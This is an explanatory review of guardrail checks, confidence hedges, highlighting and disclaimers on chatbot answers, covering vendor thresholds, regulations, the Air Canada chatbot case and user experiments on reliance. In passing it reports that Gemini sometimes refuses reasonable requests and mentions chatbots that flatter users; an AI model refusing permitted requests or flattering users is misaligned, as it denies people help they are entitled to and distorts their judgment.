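Guardrails AI, a framework with a library of ready-made checks called validators, leaves more choices to the developer. Databricks' *Guardrails AI scorers* shows how to run validators for toxic language, personal data and secrets on a set of saved responses. The developer picks the validators, sets a threshold for those that use one, and can limit the personal-data check to certain types, such as card numbers. The toxicity check returns "yes" or "no". The developer uses these results to evaluate an application, and users don't see them.

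### The suggested thresholds

| Check | Setting in the documentation | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce toxicity | No threshold given for the flag; 0.8 in a sample search for violent text | Sends the flag and scores to the application and the audit store |
| AWS grounding and relevance | 0 to 0.99; 0.7 suggested for conversational uses of the newer version | Blocks or only reports |
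| Microsoft groundedness | No adjustable threshold described | Reports or rewrites |
| Microsoft harm filters | Medium severity by default | Labels, or labels and blocks |
| Guardrails AI toxicity, in Databricks | 0.7 in the examples | Returns "yes" or "no" to the developer |

None of these settings comes with figures for how many flaws it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. AWS calls 0.7 "a reasonable starting point" but gives no data, and Databricks doesn't explain its 0.7. In its announcement of the grounding check, AWS suggests a high threshold for financial applications because they have less tolerance for error. This reasoning is consistent with the cost rule, but AWS gives no cost figures.

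The two values of 0.7 also have nearly opposite meanings, because a high score is good for grounding and bad for toxicity. Raising the grounding threshold therefore blocks more responses, while raising the toxicity threshold flags fewer. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a low toxicity threshold, such as 0.1, as "safer", which is true only in that the filter misses fewer toxic responses. The document acknowledges that the filter may then flag safe content.

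Neither AWS nor Databricks describes its scores as calibrated probabilities, so a company would have to test any threshold on its own labelled responses. If both scores were calibrated, the cost rule would show what each threshold implies. Flagging text only when it has at least a 70% chance of being toxic makes sense if a false alarm is about 2.3 times as bad as a miss. Blocking a response when it has less than a 70% chance of being grounded means blocking it when the chance of a flaw is above 30%, which makes sense if a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The refund chatbot's threshold of a 10% chance of error would correspond to a grounding threshold of 0.9.

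### How often checks fire

Vendors rarely publish how often their checks flag responses in deployed products, how often those flags are wrong, or what users do next. GitHub's statement that typically less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code is an exception, but it covers only the first of these.

Google gives even less detail about Gemini, its consumer chatbot. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, describes a system that drafts several responses, checks each for safety, ranks those that pass by quality and shows the user the best. Google acknowledges that Gemini sometimes refuses reasonable requests and sometimes gives inappropriate answers, but doesn't report how often. Users can't tell how many drafts the safety check removed.

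A company with an audit store like Salesforce's could answer some of these questions itself. Suppose an airline's employees edit or reject 50% of flagged drafts and 20% of the others. If they can't see the flags, the difference suggests that the score picks out drafts they dislike, but it isn't evidence that warnings help. To test that, the airline could show the flag on a random half of the flagged drafts, compare what employees did with each half, and have someone check which drafts were flawed.

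### Notices and highlights for consumers

Gemini keeps a footnote on the screen throughout a conversation that reads "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it," according to BGR's undated article *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, which was still in the company's help index in late November 2026, confirms that the app displays disclaimers but doesn't give their wording.

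Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place. But many people who read the summaries will never open this page.

Gemini also used to have an answer-specific display. A user who clicked a button under a response could have Google search the web for each statement and colour the text. In October 2024, Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* explained the colours:

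- **Green:** the search found content that was probably similar to the statement.
- **Orange:** the search found content that was probably different, or found nothing relevant.
- **No colour:** there was too little information to judge, or the statement wasn't meant to be factual.

A false statement could still turn green, for example if many travel sites repeated the same wrong rule about bereavement fares. Orange could mean that the search had found content contradicting a statement or had found nothing on the subject, so an accurate but obscure fact might look like an error. The feature also skipped tables and code, and it helped only users who already doubted the response enough to click.

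Google appears to have withdrawn the feature in 2026. Its New Zealand help index of 25 May still listed the double-check article. By 23 October the article had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which covers only a button that lists related links. The help index of 25 November also had no double-check article, although one heading still began with "Double-check". Google does not seem to have announced the change, and some users may still have the old button. The links don't rate any statement, and some responses have no links, so users must now do the comparison themselves.

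Another possible display highlights the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, an entry in a toolkit for designers, suggests that this could reduce overreliance but warns that such measures "can backfire" and should be tested with a product's users. The toolkit's entry *Google Gemini* gives the same warning about Gemini's disclaimer. Highlighting could backfire if users assumed that the other words were correct, since models can also give high probabilities to their mistakes.

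### Legal duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and people must get the information no later than their first interaction. Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions. It doesn't require them to score responses or warn users about a poor score.

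California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are meant to meet people's social needs. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't apply to the refund chatbot. As passed in 2025, the law requires operators to disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours of continuous use that it isn't human and suggest a break.

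SB 243 also requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Unlike the three-hour reminder, this notice depends on what the user has written. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many such referrals they made. The reports will show how often this notice appears, but not how often it was needed or whether it helped.

Neither law settles who pays when a customer relies on a wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a company to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "remarkable", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether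 it came from a page or a chatbot. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Other courts don't have to follow this small-claims decision, and the tribunal did not consider whether a "can make mistakes" notice would have protected Air Canada. A company could argue that such a notice makes it unreasonable to rely on an answer without checking it, although the tribunal rejected the airline's similar argument about the link to its policy page.

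## Experiments on warnings tied to a particular answer

Warnings on individual answers can help people catch a model's mistakes. The largest gain came when the warning marked a real error and the user could quickly find the right answer. In other experiments, warnings made people reject good advice along with bad, or agree more with both right and wrong answers. The researchers mostly prepared the answers and warnings in advance, often with half the answers wrong, so the experiments tested how people react to warnings more than how well an output check would place them.

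### Lower reliance and better-placed reliance

A warning lowers reliance if it leads people to accept fewer answers. It makes reliance more appropriate if it widens the gap between the share of right answers people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. Suppose customers accept 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If a warning cuts these shares to 70% and 50%, reliance falls but the gap stays at 20 points. If it cuts them to 88% and 50%, reliance still falls, but the gap widens to 38 points.

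For yes-or-no questions, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one, so a user's accuracy is:

**r × A_right + (1 − r) × (1 − A_wrong)**

Here r is the share of the model's answers that are right, and A_right and A_wrong are the shares of right and wrong answers that the user accepts. If a warning lowers both A_right and A_wrong by d, accuracy changes by (1 − 2r) × d. When half the model's answers are right, the change is zero. When 90% are right, a 20-point drop in both shares lowers accuracy by 16 points. An experiment in which the model is wrong half the time can therefore make a warning look harmless even if it makes users doubt right and wrong answers equally.

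### Hedges in the model's own words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer unaided. One group could use only web search. The other three had web search and also saw answers from a search engine built on a language model, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. The first of these three groups saw plain answers. In the second, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

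First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant either. People who had only the web answered 74.2% of questions correctly, so the hedges mainly offset the harm done by a system that was wrong half the time.

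The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Web only | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| System without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

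Within each group, hedges helped more when the system was wrong than they hurt when it was right. Even random hedges could have this effect because they prompted some people to search the web, which helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google," one participant wrote. In the first-person group, people said they had based 23% of their answers partly on their own web search when there was no hedge, and 34% when there was one.

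These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often hedged answers must be wrong for hedging to be worthwhile. With the first-person wording, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on right answers and raised it by 8.4 points on wrong ones. If rejecting a right answer does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, hedging is worthwhile when more than 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or 26%, of hedged answers are wrong. For the impersonal wording, the threshold is 43%. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the thresholds fall to about 4% and 8%.

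In the earlier example, a check with an AUROC of 0.80 had a precision of 12% when 2% of answers were wrong. Hedges based on that check would do more harm than good if the stakes were equal, but would be beneficial overall if they were nine to one. This assumes people would react to rare hedges as they did to frequent ones. The breakdown by right and wrong answers was also exploratory and used only four questions of each kind.

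Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied hedges that vary with the model's confidence. Each of their 301 participants saw 40 answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o had given to multiple-choice or trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. Scores computed from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information.

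In a second experiment, each explanation expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"), regardless of the model's actual confidence. People's estimates rose with the confidence expressed and with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

To simulate honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. These estimates were better calibrated than those for the ordinary explanations, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine's summary (2025) describes the wording in the experiment as linked to the model's confidence, but no participant used such a system. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched wording did not make these answers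 more accurate.

### Colours that mark the errors

The largest improvement comes from the second experiment in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Using a search tool built on GPT-3, 120 people each made three decisions about which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements marked in green if the model had given them a probability above 50% and in red otherwise. A third group saw the red marks but not the green.

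On the first two choices, where the tool was mostly right, accuracy was high in all three groups. On the third, where the tool's first reply often contained a wrong measurement, only 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

The marks worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw coloured text and began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second choice and 15 of 31 on the third. In the plain-text group, 19 people began this way on both choices. Only two of them followed up on either, and all 19 got the second choice right and the third wrong.

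The experiment tested the warnings under nearly ideal conditions. The researchers put the true measurements into the model's instructions for every question except the first question about the third choice. Errors therefore tended to appear in red and correct figures in green or without a mark, and asking again usually produced the right number. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake with high confidence both times.

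Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two ways of deciding what to highlight. Thirty programmers each corrected three short, faulty programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model, and had up to ten minutes for each. For each programmer, one program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens to which the model had given a low probability, and one had highlights on tokens that a programmer was likely to edit.

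| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Automated tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens changed | n/a | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

Programmers were significantly faster when tokens likely to be edited were highlighted than when improbable tokens were. They were also faster than programmers with no highlights, but that difference was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting improbable tokens did not help on any of the study's measures. Many of those tokens were correct, but were improbable because the model had several acceptable options, as with a new variable name or the word that begins a loop.

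The likely-edit highlights were close to an answer key, because they came from corrections that other programmers had made to the same three programs before the experiment. The researchers highlighted the tokens that at least four out of six of those programmers had changed. A working product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet.

### Doubt that spreads to good advice

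*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured reliance on good and bad advice separately. The researchers recruited 400 people for two logic questions from the US law school admission test and two estimates of the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers and could not look anything up. The researchers supplied good and bad advice at fixed rates, regardless of the model's real accuracy.

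One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same disclaimer on every piece of advice, a standing notice asking them to verify the information. A third saw improbable words highlighted in two shades of red. A fourth got advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

For the logic questions, the table shows how often people switched to the advised answer when it differed from their own. "Bad advice" includes any wrong answer, even if the person's first answer was also wrong.

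| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting significantly reduced how often people followed bad advice. People also seem to have followed good advice less often, but that drop, though almost as large, was not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions (p = 0.04, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). None of the three interventions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

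The measure is the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice, and this ratio can rise when users simply become more doubtful of all advice. If an intervention cut the two rates from 66% and 56% to 33% and 25%, the ratio would rise from 1.18 to 1.32 even though the gap shrank from 10 points to 8. The ratio for highlighting rose from 1.17 to 1.35, which looks like a bigger improvement than the 4-point increase in the gap.

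On the bean estimates, highlighting lowered the share of people who moved all or nearly all the way to a helpful estimate from 47% to 30%, and to an unhelpful one from 32% to 23%. Leaving the answer implicit lowered the share who moved at all toward a helpful estimate from 91% to 67%, perhaps because people had to do the last calculation themselves.

Highlighting also did little to help people judge their own decisions. On the logic questions, people who saw highlighted advice gained more confidence after wrongly following or ignoring it than after choosing correctly between it and their own answer. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than did people who saw it without highlighting.

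### More detail and less checking

An answer can contain several claims, so it seems sensible to show which are doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this on 192 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, four of the model's eight answers were wrong. People could follow links in the answer or use a search panel beside it.

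The 48 people in each group saw one of four displays:

- the answer alone
- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the argument with a score for each step
- the answer with improbable words shaded red

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
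| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading significantly raised overall agreement with the model, from 67.4% to 73.0%. People accepted about 6 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers, so they relied on the model more but not more selectively. The single score seems to have led people to accept fewer right answers and more wrong ones, but the study found no significant evidence that any display changed how well people told the two apart, and no significant differences in accuracy.

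Scores for each step left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. People clicked a link for 31.8% of answers, down from 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7%, down from 34.2%. The size of the drop in clicks is uncertain because the paper also gives this group's click rates as 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, and the overall rate should fall between the two. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised "all key information".

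The experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the scoring methods also differed. The model stated the single score and the step scores in words, while the shading came from token probabilities. The bar, diagram and red text also looked very different. The researchers defend this design by arguing that each level of detail calls for its own scoring method in practice. They left the scores uncalibrated to reflect current systems, so calibrated scores might have had different effects.

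### The pull of a label

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) measured how much a confidence indicator changes first impressions. Each of 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The wrong gardening answer, for example, recommended watering a snake plant every day. Some people saw no indicator or only source icons. The rest saw a sign of high or low confidence, in the form of a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the answer. The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

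On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw a low-confidence label rated the answer's accuracy at 3.62 on average, and people who saw a high-confidence label rated it at 3.77. Correctness had almost the same effect, with averages of 3.62 for wrong answers and 3.77 for right ones. The label's effect did not depend significantly on whether the answer was right, so a high-confidence label raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as ratings of right ones.

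Both effects were small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. People had nothing to decide and no way to check the answer, so the result shows that a label can shift opinion, but not that it improves decisions. Misplaced confidence may also reduce trust later. After learning whether the answer was right, people who had seen high confidence lowered their trust in the chatbot by 0.57 points on average, compared with 0.41 for those who had seen low confidence.

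### Why the results differ

Four experiments used token probabilities to decide what to mark, with different results. Coloured measurements helped car buyers, highlights did not help programmers, red words led people to doubt good advice on logic, and shading raised agreement with medical answers. Token probabilities are probably more informative for a measurement than for ordinary prose, where a word can also have a low probability because other wordings would fit. A car has one length, so a low probability suggests that the number is unreliable. In the car experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues also coloured only the numbers that people needed for their decision, and arranged for the errors to have low probabilities.

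A good score may not help people who misread it. Bo and colleagues told participants that red words were uncertain, but not that the colour reflected how probable each word was. Someone who took red to mean "probably false" would have doubted many correct statements. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, people gave conflicting accounts of what a confidence figure meant. First-person hedges may be clearer, but in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw them were less willing to use the system again than people who saw plain answers or impersonal hedges.

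None of these experiments isolates the effect of placement well. Kim and colleagues tested hedges that replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", so anyone looking for the answer had to read them. Warren and colleagues put the same high or low rating either in plain text under the answer or in a more prominent bubble, and perceived accuracy hardly differed. But participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, and a hurried customer might not notice a small label.

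The effort needed to check an answer seems to matter a great deal. In the car experiment, people could check by asking one more question, which usually gave the right figure. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, checking took a web search. Bo and colleagues allowed no outside help, so people could respond to a warning only by thinking harder or trusting the answer less.

Warnings also add less when people already check answers. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants who saw no scores clicked a link for more than half the answers, compared with about a third in the raw data from Kim and colleagues. Nearly all participants in the newer study had a degree, and many said they already knew that language models make mistakes.

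### What a missing warning implies

A warning on some answers may make the others look approved. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, a term from research on fact-checking labels for news headlines.

Some extra trust in unflagged responses is reasonable if the check works. In the earlier example of 10,000 responses, the low-threshold check left 9,330 unflagged, of which 20 were flawed. The risk in an unflagged response was about 0.2%, compared with 2% before the check. The implied truth effect does harm when trust rises more than the fall in risk justifies. If warnings are random, any extra trust in unflagged responses is a mistake.

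The random hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues therefore provide a rough test of implied truth. People who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the wrong answers. Among people who saw hedges on some answers, the impersonal group also accepted 67% of the unhedged wrong answers, while the first-person group accepted 56%. Seeing first-person hedges on some answers may have made people warier of the rest, which is the opposite of implied truth. Both groups that saw hedges accepted unhedged right answers somewhat more often (92% and 95%) than the group that saw none (89%).

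These comparisons combine estimates from separate statistical models, and the researchers did not design the experiment to make them. Half of all answers also included a hedge. When only one answer in fifty has a warning, people may be less likely to stay wary of answers without one.

Highlighting within an answer carries a similar risk, which might explain why shading raised agreement in the medical experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this explanation.

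When likely edits were highlighted, programmers left 87% of the unmarked tokens alone, compared with 79% of all tokens when nothing was highlighted. This is not clear evidence of implied truth, because the unmarked tokens needed fewer changes. But the effect could still do damage. In one program, the only highlight was on a stray "0", and deleting it was enough to pass all the automated tests. The corrected program still failed in a special case that the tests did not cover and the highlighting did not mark.

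### Better-judged trust, same decisions

The multiple-choice results from Steyvers and colleagues show how a good score can improve trust without improving decisions. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a perfectly calibrated confidence score of 60%. Sixty are right and forty are wrong, but because all 100 have the same score, the score doesn't help the user find the wrong ones.

In earlier research, people without specialist knowledge got about 35% of similar questions right. A user who would score the same alone does best by accepting all 100 answers. Learning that the model's confidence is 60% rather than 90% should lower the user's trust but should not change any of the answers.

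Even a very low score may not help the user. When a model divides its probability among four options, its top answer must get at least 25%. If the model's confidence is calibrated, that answer is at least as likely to be correct as a random guess.

Participants in the experiment kept the model's answer 82% of the time. They showed some skill in choosing which answers to change, since the model was right on 39% of those, compared with about half of all answers. But their replacements were right even less often, 33% of the time.

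A score can improve a decision only if it changes which option is best. This can happen when the user knows something the model does not, such as whether a flight has already departed, or when the user is free to wait. The participants had to pick one of four options, but a customer who sees a confidence of 60% can put off an $800 booking until an employee confirms the refund rule.

A score can also help users choose which answers to check when time is limited. Suppose an airline employee has 20 draft answers, ten with a calibrated confidence of 95% and ten with 60%. The employee should expect 4.5 errors in total. On average, the employee would find 1.1 errors by checking five drafts at random and two by checking five of the low-confidence drafts.

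This gain depends on how often a check reveals the truth. If it does so only half the time, the five checks of low-confidence drafts find one error on average, about the same as reliable checks of drafts picked at random. Hard medical questions may be closer to this case. One participant in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right, no better than guessing.

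## Experiments on standing warnings about error, bias and flattery

There is little evidence that a general standing notice changes what people do with a chatbot's answers. More specific warnings have had larger effects, though not always good ones. Telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their political party made them less willing to accept accurate information. A warning that a chatbot might flatter its users lowered their trust in it but did not clearly reduce its influence on them.

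### The precision of a notice that is always on

A standing notice flags every response, so its precision equals the base rate. If 2% of the refund chatbot's answers are wrong, 98% of its notices appear beside right answers. If the notice makes customers equally likely to discard right and wrong answers, then by the cost rule it does more good than harm only if acting on a wrong answer is more than 49 times as harmful as discarding a right one.

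A notice can do better than this if it leads people to check answers instead of discarding them. An experiment on a standing notice is therefore most informative if it includes both right and wrong answers and records whether people checked them. None of the experiments below does both well.

### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI to complete a task, such as choosing a product or answering a medical question. They found that general warnings about hallucination are among the easiest measures for a company to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Citing sources worked more reliably, probably because it makes an answer easier to check. Describing where a particular system tends to fail also looked promising, and in one study it helped people catch errors in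 three kinds of task. The refund chatbot, for example, might carry a notice that its answers are often wrong about claims made after travel.

The conclusion about general warnings is based on only a handful of experiments. According to the review's table, all 18 listed studies examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism, which the review defines as recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. If a warning has no effect on reliance, a study that measures only reliance can't show whether people ignored the warning or tried to check the answer and missed the error.

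In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, the students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Some also saw a prominent notice in ChatGPT's own wording: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

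The word "fail" in the title is a little strong for this result. The margin of error is wide enough that the notice could have cut the rate to roughly 8% or doubled it to roughly 32%. The students were also wary to begin with. They gave the advice about half the weight that people give advisers on average in similar experiments, so a notice had little room to lower it. Because the researchers made each case fit both diagnoses, following the advice was not clearly a mistake, so the experiment could measure how much students relied on the advice but not whether they relied on it too much.

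Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues measured opinions instead in *AI talking science*. They asked 508 people in Germany to imagine a friend wanting advice about sunscreen that contains nanoparticles, and showed them a chatbot's answers. Half the experimental conditions included a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count. People's existing attitudes toward chatbots mattered far more than the disclaimer.

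Fifty-five percent of participants failed a check related to the disclaimer, so many may not have taken it in, but excluding them did not substantially change the results. The chatbot's information was correct, so a disclaimer that made people doubt it would have left them less well informed. The lack of an effect here is therefore not necessarily bad.

The most encouraging result comes from *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a study of 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university. The students answered a difficult question alone and then revised their answers with the help of a GPT-4 tutor. For some of the students, the tutor ended each reply with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to verify the information. The tutor often gave poor advice on this question, and scores fell after students used it, by an average of 0.14 marks out of 1 without the disclaimer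 and 0.05 with it.

That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Students who saw the disclaimer also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which might mean they questioned it more closely. They still did slightly worse than they had done alone. Because the tutor's advice was mostly unhelpful, anything that made students ignore it would have protected their scores. The experiment doesn't show whether the disclaimer would also have led them to ignore good advice.

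Placement could explain why this disclaimer seemed to work when the one about sunscreen did not, though none of these experiments compared the same wording in different places. A sentence at the end of every reply is harder to miss than a message shown once. The disclaimer in the earlier experiment on logic questions, which improved one measure of reliance, also came with each piece of advice. But the notice that had no detectable effect on medical students apparently came with each piece of advice too.

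### An AI that repeats one mistake

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) use "bias" to mean a systematic error, not unfairness to a group. Their participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. Some participants learned that mostly dark cells meant disease, and others learned that mostly light cells did.

A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the 10 with one particular mix of colours, such as 60% dark and 40% light. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. If they had picked up the AI's bias, they would keep making its mistake.

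The table shows how often participants misclassified samples with the mix that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment combine two versions of the task.

| | Warned, AI on | Not warned, AI on | Warned, AI off | Not warned, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 people) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Experiment 2 (198 people) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Experiment 3 (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

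In the first experiment, the warning said that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Another group read the equivalent statement that 80% were correct, and misclassified 20% of these samples while the AI was on. The difference between these two groups was not significant, so the evidence is weak for Vicente and Matute's recommendation to emphasise the risk of error over accuracy.

The other two experiments used a general message that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. With the AI on, this message lowered the error rate by about 12 points in one experiment and by a non-significant 3 points in the other. The two experiments used almost the same procedure, so the true effect is probably between these figures.

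Experiment 3 also included people who read the warning but had no AI. They misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong. Across all 60 samples, the published averages imply an error rate of about 3% for people working alone and 6% for people with the AI, whether or not they had read the warning. The AI was right 83% of the time, but using it made people less accurate, and the warning did not prevent this.

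Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people after the AI was off. Their evidence from Experiment 3 is that unwarned people did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Experiment 2 is better evidence for a lasting benefit, because warned people made significantly fewer errors overall and the gap did not shrink noticeably once the AI was off.

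These conditions were unusually good for a warning because participants could check each recommendation against the picture, whereas a customer can't tell from a chatbot's answer alone that a refund rule is wrong.

### A warning that blocked accurate information

Political bias in a chatbot gives people a motive to resist its arguments as well as a reason to doubt them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) recruited 2,144 people in the US who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT over three rounds. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

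Before the conversation, one group saw no message. A second read a general notice that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the participant opposed. A fourth read the same message along with facts about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

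| Message | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Biased against your party | 0.93 |
| Biased against your party, with facts about Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest message therefore cut persuasion by 28%. Without a message, 34% of people gave up their mistaken belief completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest message. If the economists are right, that message left about 12 more people in every 100 with a false belief. The general notice, which most resembles the disclaimers on real chatbots, had no detectable effect.

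The warning depended on the reader's party, not on whether ChatGPT's answers were slanted. Republicans read that its training data leaned left, and Democrats read that it leaned right. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given money to both sides, so the researchers could support either message with true facts. Both versions made people more resistant to the same kind of argument.

People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. In the classroom experiment, writing longer messages looked like a sign of healthy doubt, but DiGiuseppe and Robison think people in this experiment were defending their existing views. A company that counts challenges to its chatbot's answers as evidence that a warning works could mistake defensiveness for healthy doubt, because users can challenge a correct answer as vigorously as a wrong one.

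The experiment doesn't show whether the message would also protect people from a chatbot that spreads falsehoods. If the message reduced belief in true and false claims equally, it would mainly prevent users of a mostly accurate chatbot from learning true things.

### Showing people a model's bias

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a warning more detailed than a sentence, a chart showing how far an AI supposedly favoured one ethnic group. They asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole, based on profiles adapted from real criminal records. Black and white candidates had the same mix of criminal histories, so a difference in treatment would point to bias.

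Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The recommendations were right half the time, and the figures in the charts were randomly generated.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
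| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer, because the gap shrank and other measures changed similarly. But participants made more decisions in each successive condition, which would shrink the gap even if the charts had no effect. A person who judges only four Black and four white candidates will often do better on one group by luck. The last row of the table gives the average gap for people who are right 60% of the time whatever a candidate's race. This gap is close to the one in the study.

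Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran before the study showed no significant effect from the unequal numbers. The close match still makes the result weak evidence that the charts reduced bias. They also report that the accuracy of decisions to deny parole rose from 45% when people worked alone to 63% with the charts. But more than half of all the denials made alone must have been correct, because half the candidates had reoffended and 60% of the decisions made alone were right. An average of 45% is possible only because it gives equal weight to each person, including those who denied parole to very few candidates.

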